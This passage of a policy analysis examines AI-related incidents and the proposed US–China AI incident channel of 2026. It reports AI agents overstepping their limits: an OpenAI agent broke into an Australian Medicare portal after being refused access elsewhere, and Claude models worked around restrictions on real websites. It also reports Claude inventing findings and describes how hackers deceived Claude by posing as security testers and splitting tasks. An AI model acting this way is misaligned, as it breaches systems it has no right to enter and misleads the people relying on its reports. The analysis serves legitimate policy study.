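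An unanswered line can therefore be worse than none. Officials without a line turn at once to the embassy, a third country or the technical teams, while those with one may spend the first hours waiting and then take the lack of a reply as a sign of guilt. The danger is greatest for people who learned about hotlines from the Cold War and expect a prompt reply. An official who knows the Chinese record would send the same question by other routes at the same time, and would not put forces on alert just because nobody answered.

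## Three incidents involving AI, and who told whom

Between November 2025 and September 2026, the public learned of three incidents involving AI that gave one government reason to question another. The AI company Anthropic caught hackers using its model to spy on about thirty organisations, and attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. An OpenAI research model broke into an Australian government website, although nobody had told it to. American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo. There is no public record of any government using a hotline or a directory of contacts in any of these cases. Companies were the first to know about the spying and the Australian break-in, and Beijing seems to have learned about the ship from CNN.

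### The espionage campaign that Anthropic detected

Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 because of the hackers' sustained use of its model, Claude. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), over the next ten days the company closed accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and shared information with authorities it has not named. It told the public about two months later, on 13 November.

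Anthropic calls the hackers GTG-1002. They went after roughly 30 targets in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins and found signs that the hackers had handed their access to other teams for longer-term use.

Human operators chose the targets. They told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and their software split the job into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude then scouted the networks, broke in, sorted the stolen data and wrote up the results. The operators stepped in at a few points, for instance to approve the move from scouting to breaking in, or to decide which data to take. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving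 the next step.

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, but does not say whether it was counting hours, steps or something else. At its peak the campaign involved thousands of requests, often several per second. The company's first announcement mistakenly gave the rate as thousands per second, and it soon corrected the error.

Some security researchers thought Anthropic had made too much of the case. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, doubted that attackers could get a model to follow instructions so reliably when other users often could not. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that the company had published no technical indicators, such as server addresses, that others could use to look for the same intruders. Sceptics also noted that the hackers had used ordinary tools and got into only a few of their targets.

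Anthropic had already conceded part of this. It reported that the hackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, and that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. Claude claimed, for example, to have obtained login details that didn't work. These weaknesses make the campaign less impressive as automation, but cast little doubt on whether it happened.

The lack of published evidence is a bigger problem for diplomacy. Anthropic did not publicly explain how it had linked the hackers to the Chinese state, though it may have told the authorities. A government that wanted to question Beijing would have needed specifics, as the United States found when Russia dismissed its 2016 hotline message as vague. The Chinese embassy in Washington denied Chinese involvement, and the foreign ministry repeated that China opposes hacking.

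Several channels were available in principle. The United States could have invoked China's 2015 promise to help investigate malicious activity coming from its territory, or its national response team could have sent indicators to China's CNCERT. Other governments whose agencies were among the targets could have tried the UN directory. There is no public sign that any government used these channels before Anthropic's announcement. The operation was deliberate, so China would probably have denied it. Asking might also have revealed to the hackers how much Anthropic had found, but that risk was limited because the company was already closing their accounts.

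The 2015 pledge on trade secrets would have been hard to apply, because it depends on the purpose of the theft. The hackers had Claude search one technology company's databases for proprietary information, which looks like commercial espionage, but they also targeted government agencies.

The victim of an intrusion usually has to guess at its purpose, but Anthropic had a new kind of evidence, the hackers' instructions. In a case like the power company's, such records might show whether an intruder had asked for turbine designs or for a way to shut down the substations.

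Such records have limits as evidence. These hackers lied to Claude about who they were, and an attacker who runs a downloadable model on its own machines leaves no record with any company. Anthropic also says it sees only what people do with Claude. Where the records exist, they may still be the best available evidence of an intruder's purpose. But the cyber hotlines connect governments, which don't have these records.

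Claude also invented findings, so an official in the attacking state who relied on its reports could have believed that the team had access to a system it had never entered. If that official had then tried to answer a foreign government honestly, part of the answer would have been wrong.

A year later, Anthropic came across another state's possible military preparations. In September 2026, the company announced that it had stopped a user linked to Iran from using Claude to collect information on American naval forces and build targeting material. Schuler (2026) notes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the user also had Claude research weaknesses in ships' communications equipment. The United States had been at war with Iran that spring, so a government would normally expect its own intelligence services to provide this information.

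### The break-in at an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent inside OpenAI was assigned to research medical spending. It was a research model without the usual safeguards of the company's public products. The agent tried to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The portal provided researchers and the public with total figures on health spending and drug subsidies. The agent got past the public pages and retrieved non-public data.

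Nobody in the Australian government noticed the intrusion. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, later said it was the first known case of an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to the government's computer systems. The data was "not particularly sensitive", he said, and its protections were not very strong, but nobody had asked the agent to bypass them.

On 23 November, at Senator Fatima Payman's request, the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. The timeline below draws on Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which goes through those documents, and Associated Press' *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), which reports on the prime minister's announcement.

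| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew by then |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am in Canberra | The agent enters the portal | Apparently nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing "billions" of past runs | OpenAI |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security flaws | OpenAI; nobody in Canberra has read the email |
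| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia's security team finds the email in a "daily sweep" | One team at the agency |
| 14 September | The team begins checking the flaw and alerts the agency's technology executives | The agency's technology managers |
| 15 September | The team confirms the flaw | The same managers, at least |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute | The centre of government |
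| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | The government now has a clear account |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese speaks to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and announces the breach | The public |

The break-in took place 97 days before the announcement. OpenAI told Services Australia nothing for the first 83 days. Its security team recorded the incident up to 54 days after the break-in, and OpenAI wrote to the agency at least 29 days after that.

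The first of these delays is easier to excuse, because OpenAI had nothing to report until it found the incident by searching through an enormous number of old runs. The later delay is harder to defend. OpenAI may have wanted to finish checking what its models had done on other Australian government sites, but the flaw was still there when Services Australia tested for it in September, so anyone else could have found and used it while OpenAI was preparing its email.

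The Australian government's response then took two weeks. The email went unread for almost 36 hours, and a weekend followed. The agency spent two working days confirming that the flaw existed. The officials who coordinate the national response to cyber incidents learned of it only about four days after that. OpenAI had offered a briefing in its first email, but officials were not briefed until twelve days later. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, said the government had not been confident until then that it knew what the agent had done.

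Part of the reason may be how OpenAI wrote to the agency. It sent an email about a "security vulnerability" to an inbox for tips from the public. Staff who handle such tips check whether the flaw is real and fix it, and those at Services Australia did so fairly promptly once they had read the message. But the email also disclosed that a foreign company's AI had used the flaw to get inside a government server. That was a matter for ministers, and nobody at the inbox was responsible for recognising this.

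Albanese had good grounds for calling the manner of notification unacceptable. OpenAI could reasonably reply that it had followed the normal practice of reporting a flaw privately to whoever runs the system, but that practice is designed for researchers who find a flaw and go no further. A company whose own software has already exploited the flaw should telephone someone senior at the victim organisation. Albanese's complaint that OpenAI took "way too long" was also fair, though he made it after his own agencies had taken nine days to tell his office.

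#### Where the accounts differ

Albanese dated the break-in to 18 June, while the timeline based on the released documents puts it on 19 June. Both dates probably refer to the same hour, because early morning on 19 June in Canberra was still 18 June in the United States. The Associated Press had to correct the date in its story. Such a mismatch is trivial once explained, but in a tense exchange between rivals it could lead technicians to search the wrong day's logs.

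The differences over what happened matter more. OpenAI's email described what the agent could do on the server, including reading parts of internal files and creating a small test file. The company had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information, deleted data or established continuing access. Australian ministers accepted that no personal information was involved. But they described the event as an intrusion, and Albanese said an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges.

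OpenAI's public statement referred to "models" and to activity involving several government departments, whereas ministers spoke mainly of one agent and one portal. The failed attempt at the health institute may explain some of the difference. Text messages in the released documents also show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. OpenAI had introduced a new framework for disclosing such cases the week before Albanese spoke.

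#### What a call to Washington would have achieved

Australia and the United States are close allies whose cyber agencies work together constantly, and both take part in the ASEAN Regional Forum. The Associated Press account of the announcement mentions no message from the US government. OpenAI could have asked an American agency to alert its Australian counterpart, and that message would probably have reached a more senior reader. The directories don't list companies, although later proposals would require AI developers to report incidents.

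If Australia had spotted the intrusion on 19 June, traced it to an American company and asked Washington for an explanation, the State Department could truthfully have replied that it knew nothing. OpenAI's security team, if asked, might have known nothing either. That answer could have remained true for up to 54 days. A faster hotline would not have helped, because nobody yet had the information.

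An ally would probably have accepted this and waited. If the portal had belonged to China's health ministry, Chinese officials would have faced an intrusion by a prominent American AI company and would have had little reason to believe the American government's flat denial.

Hotlines exist so that each side can ask what the other intended, but nobody could have answered that question here, even after OpenAI had found the incident. OpenAI intended the agent to research medical spending. When the agent was refused access, it looked for another way in. Albanese assumed that the research had a commercial purpose, which may be right but would not explain the break-in.

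A victim in this position instead needs to know what the agent touched, whether the access has ended, whether other copies are still running and what the company has changed. OpenAI's email covered the first two reasonably well. A government can add that none of its agencies ordered the intrusion, which would matter a great deal to a rival, but it has to get nearly everything else from the company.

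#### Other agents that went too far

In 2026 an agent from an OpenAI evaluation also broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) compares such tests to launching a guided missile that then veers off course. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their software had broken into other companies' networks during routine internal testing.

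On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

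In July, a Claude model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police had marked it as spam, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune reported that October. Their complaint was similar to Albanese's about OpenAI. No foreign government was involved, but a similar message to another country's coastguard or emergency line could be much harder to dismiss, and the developer might not find out for weeks that its model had sent it.

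### The false report about a Chinese ship

The third incident involved a false intelligence report rather than an intrusion. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes how the report circulated across the American military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. That false claim had come from an AI chatbot.

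CNN did not give exact dates, but its sources described the order of events:

1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence relating to the ship's cargo manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components.
3. The analyst used AI again to put the result into the format of a standard intelligence report, which then circulated within the military.
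4. Commanders drew up plans to intercept the ship. Armed personnel prepared to board it, and military aircraft took off.
5. Before anyone boarded, a closer look at the intelligence revealed where the claim had come from, and the military called off the operation.

The ship sailed on, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. The ship's identity is not public, and CNN could not find out what it was actually carrying. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) adds that CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

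All of this comes from four anonymous people. Two described the boarding party and two the aircraft, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's questions. US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One source's remark that the report "almost started a war" is a personal judgement. China might well have responded to a boarding with protests and sanctions, not force. Even so, a boarding would have been a serious confrontation at a very bad time.

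#### How the error came to light

The summaries of CNN's story disagree about who caught the mistake. Schuler and The Straits Times credit officials who re-examined the intelligence, while The Jerusalem Post credits an analyst at Special Operations Command. It matters whether this was a required check or one alert person's doubts, because a required check could be expected to catch the next error too. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military and intelligence agencies have no common standard for verifying AI output.

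The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. People tend to be somewhat suspicious of a chatbot's answer when they see it on a screen, but the analyst had turned this one into a report that looked like any other. Its readers had no obvious reason to ask whether a person had drawn the conclusion. They would normally assume that an analyst had compared several sources, when in this case the chatbot had compared them.

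环球时报's *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只* (2026) ("CNN Reveals: US Forces, Misled by AI, Nearly Stormed a Chinese Ship"), from the Chinese-language edition of the Global Times, reports that many Chinese social media users thought the military was blaming AI for its own poor analysis. The newspaper recalls that American intelligence was wrong without AI about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion and about the Sudanese medicine factory that American missiles destroyed in 1998.

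The sceptics have a point, since the analyst and several layers of command all accepted the claim. Biddle also stresses that the chatbot was used under direct human supervision, and objects that the case got far less attention than more speculative disasters. But the chatbot still mattered, because it let one person produce a finished report without the colleagues who might once have questioned the manifest.

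#### Whether anyone called Beijing

None of the detailed accounts mentions American contact with Beijing, before or after the military called off the operation. The Chinese coverage relied on CNN and reported no earlier warning from Washington. China therefore probably learned of the episode from the press months later, six days before Xi Jinping was due in Washington for a state visit.

The cyber directories and the links between technical teams had no obvious role, because nobody had broken into a computer system. The relevant channel was the defence telephone link or, failing that, the American embassy in Beijing. But a call on the defence link can take 48 hours or more to arrange, and the aircraft were already flying.

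American officials would also have hesitated to ask. If the ship really had been carrying nuclear components, asking might have given its crew time to hide or dump them. To be convincing, the officials would have had to reveal that they were intercepting communications about the cargo. And they would probably not have believed a simple denial.

A 1993 case suggests what asking could still have achieved. That July the United States told China that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China denied it, but the Americans did not believe the denial. American ships and aircraft followed the Yinhe for weeks, until the two governments agreed on an inspection in a Saudi port. By early September the inspectors had established that the chemicals were not on board. The affair caused lasting resentment in China, and Washington refused to apologise.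 But the false intelligence did not lead to a forced boarding, because the two sides found a way to check the cargo without having to trust each other.

In 2026 American officials found the error themselves before it did any visible damage, which was much quicker than an inspection and did not require them to tell China anything. For a false report of this kind, the most useful person to call first is whoever wrote it. A call to Beijing is more useful if nobody at home can trace the claim, or if China has already noticed the aircraft.

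If the boarding had gone ahead, China would have demanded an explanation at once. The American officials answering the hotline would have repeated the chatbot's claim that the ship was carrying nuclear components, not yet knowing that it was false. They would have been speaking with the authority of the American government, and Chinese officials who knew what the ship was carrying could have taken the claim for a deliberate pretext.

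The Americans also had reason to tell Beijing after the operation was cancelled. China may have seen some of the activity around its ship, and a short explanation would have shown good faith. But most governments would probably have kept quiet, because an explanation would have exposed intelligence methods and an embarrassing failure, in the middle of a war, to a government that might not have noticed anything.

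China's public response came largely from academics and industry figures. Shen Yi of Fudan University told Feng that the two countries needed ways to keep technical failures from turning into security crises, and that they could do this without sharing algorithms or military models. Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for AI incidents that same month. Tian Feng, formerly of the research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, suggested that analysts keep checking every claim against several sources.

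## The US–China channel for AI incidents agreed in 2026

At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Each government described it in one sentence. By early December it was still not publicly known who would answer a message, what should trigger one, or whether the channel was working. It is also unclear whether the channel covers attacks by states or only accidents, and that scope largely determines what a caller could expect to learn.

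### One meeting in Geneva

Scholars at Fudan University trace the official talks to November 2023, when Biden and Xi met in Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that their governments should discuss AI. The first meeting took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's head of North American affairs led the Chinese side. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese protested American restrictions on their AI industry.

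Both sides called the meeting constructive and signalled interest in another. But it produced no joint statement, project or rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, and no second round followed before Biden left office. The two governments probably had different aims. Washington wanted to discuss the risks of AI without reopening its controls on chip exports, which Beijing considered the main problem.

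Biden and Xi agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was an easy promise, since neither military was known to want to hand that decision to a machine. The agreement also doesn't cover the information people use to make decisions. When American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in 2026, humans made every decision, but they relied on a report that a chatbot had written.

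### From Beijing to New York

The Trump administration did not hold its own AI talks with China until September 2026. Concern about AI models had grown by then. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company at first gave it only to selected organisations. That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve met the heads of large American banks to discuss the danger.

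When Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, he and Xi agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, confirmed this four days later, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). One contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* thought the start of such institution-building was among the summit's most important results, though few people noticed it. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the talks would take place before Xi's visit to Washington.

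The talks took place in New York, during a weekend of trade negotiations between Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reports that on 20 September Bessent told reporters the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He compared AI to other cross-border activities and said it was important for the world's two leading AI powers to become less opaque to each other.

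*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US left chip export controls out of the proposal and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. Four days later, China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI under their mechanism for economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026), which would place the Geneva talks in a different process.

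On the day of the Washington summit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" (Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026)). Xi urged safeguards to keep the technology under human control (The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026)). Trump could accept an incident channel without changing his position, because it doesn't restrict what American companies may build. This lack of restrictions is also the main reason to doubt that the agreement signals wider convergence on AI safety.

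### Two versions of one agreement

The White House published its list of results late on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own on Saturday. The table compares the two lists' passages on AI, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

| Subject | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of an AI Dialogue |
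| Purpose of the talks | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one "for SI incidents" | Agree to establish one "for AI incidents" |

Most of the differences are small. The White House treats the dialogue as already established, presumably because of the New York talks, but both governments treat the channel as not yet set up. Both also call it a "communication channel", which sounds broader than Bessent's notification mechanism because it suggests that the recipient might ask questions and get answers, rather than only receive a notification.

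The difference between "SI" and "AI" looks more serious. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese text does not use the term. On 29 September, the White House announced that Trump had signed an executive order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in American usage.

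The two governments probably use "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, since Trump and Bessent use it that way. Researchers normally reserve the word for systems far more capable than people at almost everything. If the channel covered only incidents involving such systems, the break-in at the Australian Medicare portal would not have qualified.

The risk is that a term will be misunderstood in translation. If an American official reported an "SI incident" after an AI agent accessed the wrong server, a night-duty officer in Beijing could think the United States had lost control of something much more powerful. The sender could avoid this by naming the model and describing what it did.

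Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh of eight items, after drug enforcement and before the loan of two pandas to Zoo Atlanta, which gives some idea of the channel's prominence. The planned memorandum on military crises appears separately below the list, so China has kept the two arrangements apart, at least on paper. As a result, neither might handle an incident like the one with the Chinese ship. Officials on the AI channel might regard a planned boarding as a military matter, while the officers on the military line might know nothing about the chatbot.

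### What happened in November

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command. He also repeated that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). According to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the new dialogue would move forward at the coming summit in Shenzhen.

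Trump and Xi met there on 19 November for about an hour. Xi said their countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure AI always remains under human control. Xinhua's report on the meeting, which the Chinese government put on its website, mentions an action plan for the overall relationship but not the AI dialogue or the incident channel.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed it would be good to have "minimum guardrails" but had not defined the term, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation of the technology. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' approaches. Both approaches are compatible with an incident channel but give officials little guidance on what it should do.

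It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place as a separate meeting. Officials may well have discussed AI in Shenzhen, since Bessent was due to travel there, and the presidents' conversation could be counted as the exchange. Coverage of the summit reports no decision on how the channel would work.

The 2015 agreement on commercial espionage is a rough benchmark. Ministers had settled guidelines for requests and replies within ten weeks of that year's summit. Ten weeks after the 2026 Washington summit, nothing comparable was public. The channel has not necessarily failed, since the 2015 hotline took more than eight months to set up. The two presidents are also due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

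### What the officials on duty would need to know

When the United States and Russia announced their cyber links in 2013, the White House named the offices at each end and described what each link would carry. The 2026 US–China texts do not include these details. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the public statements do not identify who would staff the channel or explain what would happen after an alert.

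Office hours alone could delay an alert by more than two days. Washington and Beijing are twelve hours apart in summer. If an American official sent an alert at nine on a Friday morning, it would arrive at nine in the evening in Beijing, and a Chinese office that worked ordinary weekdays would read it 60 hours later, on Monday morning. OpenAI's email to Australia waited almost 36 hours in an inbox that staff checked daily. A channel for AI incidents needs people at both ends around the clock, and neither government has promised this.

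The texts don't set a notification threshold either. Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. The Medicare break-in would have met a threshold based on unauthorised access to a foreign government's computers, but not one based on proven damage, since the data was not very sensitive. Without an agreed threshold, a government can decide that an embarrassing incident was too minor to report.

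An alert containing only "one of our models has accessed your systems" would mostly cause alarm. The recipient also needs to know the server addresses, the times and their time zone, whether the access has ended and how to reach the developer. But these details can show an attacker where the recipient's defences are weak, so both governments have some reason to be vague.

The recipient's duties are the hardest part to agree on. The recipient might have to acknowledge the alert, investigate, keep the details confidential, or refrain from retaliating while it checks. The texts mention none of these duties. China's record on the defence telephone link suggests that a duty to reply quickly would be hard to obtain. A warning is easier to agree on, because the sender can pass on useful facts even if nobody answers. Russia's notice before its 2024 missile strike on Dnipro worked this way.

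Without these details, the channel is arguably only an intention, though the omissions may be deliberate. Leaders can announce a channel at a summit and leave its procedures to officials. Some procedures may also stay secret because they would help an attacker, such as the exact threshold below which the two governments won't share information about an incident. The offices, hours and deadlines for acknowledging a message are less sensitive, and publishing them would give outsiders some way to judge whether the channel exists.

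### Whose incidents count

Bessent has described the channel's scope in two ways. In September he spoke of AI incidents that could affect national security, which would include an attack by anyone. In November, according to EconoTimes, he described a way for each government to alert the other quickly when one of its own models was involved in something serious. The official texts fit both descriptions.

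The table shows how three possible scopes would apply to three invented incidents.

| Scope | An American company's agent breaks into a Chinese ministry without instructions | Criminals use a Chinese model against American hospitals | A Chinese agency uses an American model to spy on American companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents with a country's own models | Washington warns Beijing | Outside the channel | Outside the channel |
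| Accidents and misuse by criminals | Washington warns Beijing | Beijing warns Washington, if it knows | Outside the channel |
| Any serious AI incident, including state operations | Washington warns Beijing | Beijing warns Washington, if it knows | Washington asks Beijing and probably gets a denial |

The narrowest scope, in which each government reports only its own companies' accidents, has several advantages. Such reports are more believable because they are embarrassing to make, and they don't require either government to accuse the other. The channel might also stay open when relations were bad, because neither side could use it to criticize the other.

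But a victim usually can't tell at first whether an intrusion is an accident, a crime or an act of state. If the Medicare portal had been Chinese and only the model's home country could start the conversation, Beijing would have been waiting for a warning from a government that didn't know about the intrusion. A channel for accidents must therefore also let the victim ask whether an accident has happened.

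An accidents-only channel could also give spies a new excuse. Governments accused of intrusions by human hackers have had to deny involvement or blame criminals. An intelligence agency whose AI-run intrusion is discovered could instead claim that a model acted on its own. The victim could test this claim by asking for the model's logs and for proof that the access had ended. A developer whose model had really acted on its own could often provide both, but an intelligence agency would be very reluctant to.

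Bessent's phrase about a country's own models is also a problem because responsibility for an incident can't simply follow the nationality of the model. The model used in the 2025 espionage case, Claude, was American, so a literal reading of the phrase would have Washington warn Beijing about hackers who, in Anthropic's view, worked for Beijing. And if criminals run a downloaded Chinese model, Beijing may have nothing to report.

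In Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander quote Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, who thinks the dialogue could produce a "crisis management mechanism". The two governments would define red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by third parties. MacCarthy and Schonander think the next phase of talks cannot deliver this much. They would prefer frequent contact between technical experts in the main agencies, without treating it as a negotiation over concessions.

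MacCarthy and Schonander are probably right to put technical work before Triolo's red lines. The red lines would cover operations that the United States and China both conduct and deny, and the two have argued about those for more than a decade. Experts could agree much sooner on how to describe a runaway agent. Contact between experts would not be enough in a crisis, however, because model testers cannot promise that their government did not intend an intrusion. The technical desk also needs a way to reach officials who can speak for the state.

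### Why finance and trade officials matter

Treasury secretaries do not usually negotiate security channels. The 2013 links with Russia connected security and technical offices, and law-enforcement officials ran the 2015 cybercrime dialogue with China. Bessent may not run the AI channel once it exists, but China's commerce ministry has said follow-up to the New York talks, where the two sides first discussed AI, will continue under the economic and trade consultations.

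This has advantages. Bessent and He Lifeng speak often and have direct access to their presidents. Chinese officials are reluctant to talk to Americans before the leadership has agreed on a line, and He Lifeng is more likely than a defence official to get permission quickly. The economic talks also kept going through disputes that would once have stopped military contacts. The Shenzhen summit went ahead even though the United States had announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced AI chips three days earlier, on 16 November.

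The disadvantage of running the channel through the US Treasury and China's commerce ministry is that neither can work out what an AI agent did on a server or order a spy agency to withdraw from one. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues more broadly that neither government has yet brought together the technical ability to test models, authority over national security, knowledge of industrial policy and diplomatic coordination. Moving the channel to another ministry would not solve the problem, because that ministry would lack one of the others. An alert to the Treasury has to reach the security agencies and the AI company within minutes, and there is no public plan for that yet.

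Trade officials may also be tempted to use the AI dialogue as leverage. The current tariff truce runs until 10 January 2027. If it lapsed, China could suspend the dialogue in protest, as it suspended a joint cyber working group in 2014. Guo Jiakun has described the dialogue as "integral to" the constructive relationship that Xi wants, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). That commitment is welcome while relations are good, but tying the dialogue to the wider relationship also makes it easier to withhold when relations worsen. The two governments could reduce this risk by agreeing to keep the incident channel open even if the wider talks stop.

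A Chinese commentator quoted in Asia Times argued that Washington won't compromise on what China really wants, such as access to technology, and seeks the greatest political gain while giving up as little as possible. He expected American interest in cooperation to fade after the midterm elections, and saw the talks as a way for Washington to push through global rules that suit the United States.

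The chip restrictions of 16 November support part of this argument. But Bessent was still promoting the channel a week after the elections, so the interest did not vanish at once. The complaint about global rules does not fit the incident channel well, because the channel imposes none. China would benefit from an early warning that an American AI agent was loose in its hospitals whether or not it could buy more chips. The argument helps explain why Beijing might be slow to share technical information that it fears could be used to tighten the next round of controls.

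### What supporters hope for

Supporters mostly value the channel as a beginning. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told ABC News that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management could make stability between the two countries less dependent on their leaders. This matters because the relationship in 2026 has depended heavily on Trump and Xi's personal rapport, which a future president may not share. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) also think that the May summit moved AI into a more pragmatic framework and that the long-term prospects for cooperation are promising.

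Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted that the Washington summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. In *Before the first AI crisis*, their paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, they argue that the two capitals need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. The history of earlier lines supports them up to a point, since practice helps only if officials are allowed to answer. Routine traffic kept the American and Russian risk reduction centres in practice, but test calls on the US–China defence link did not make Chinese officials more willing to take sensitive calls.

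Officials could get that practice by reporting minor incidents, such as an agent that probed a foreign website and failed to get in. They would learn which details the other side needs, with little political risk. Such reports would also test whether each government can get information from its own companies. Neither text requires developers to tell their government anything, so a promise to warn the other side currently depends on what OpenAI, Anthropic or their Chinese competitors choose to disclose.

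The other doubt is that the channel would, for now, exclude every other country. Australia, for example, would have no claim to a warning about an American agent in its systems. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy in Washington, suggested in September that a US–China notification mechanism could set a precedent for other countries. At the press briefing reported in Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026), a journalist asked whether China had moved towards an American model of governance by joining a bilateral dialogue. Guo answered that the UN should remain the main channel and that China would also keep talking to the United States. The bilateral and UN approaches are easy to reconcile in principle, since most advanced models come from American and Chinese developers, and warnings between those two governments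 could later go to other countries through the UN directory.

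## Proposals for new channels

Researchers and governments have proposed four main ways to fill the gaps in existing channels: extending the rules of the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement to autonomous systems, building more robust hotlines that carry standardized messages, requiring AI companies to report incidents, and having those companies warn each other. Only mandatory incident reporting has become law so far, in the EU and three American states, and none of these laws requires developers to warn victims in other countries.

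### Rules for autonomous systems

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. The paper covers military AI in general, but this proposal focuses on autonomous systems in the air and at sea, such as drones and uncrewed ships. A human captain understands an order like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", but an autonomous vessel may not. When an autonomous vessel approaches another ship, that ship's crew can't tell whether an officer ordered the manoeuvre.

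Under the agreement, states could tell each other when they planned to use such systems in disputed areas, and the systems would follow agreed rules near other forces. If a vessel broke the rules, officers from the two militaries would consult, possibly over a hotline during the encounter. The owner might explain that the vessel had malfunctioned and return it to manual control. If the agreement closely followed the 1972 one, the two sides would discuss the case again at a yearly review.

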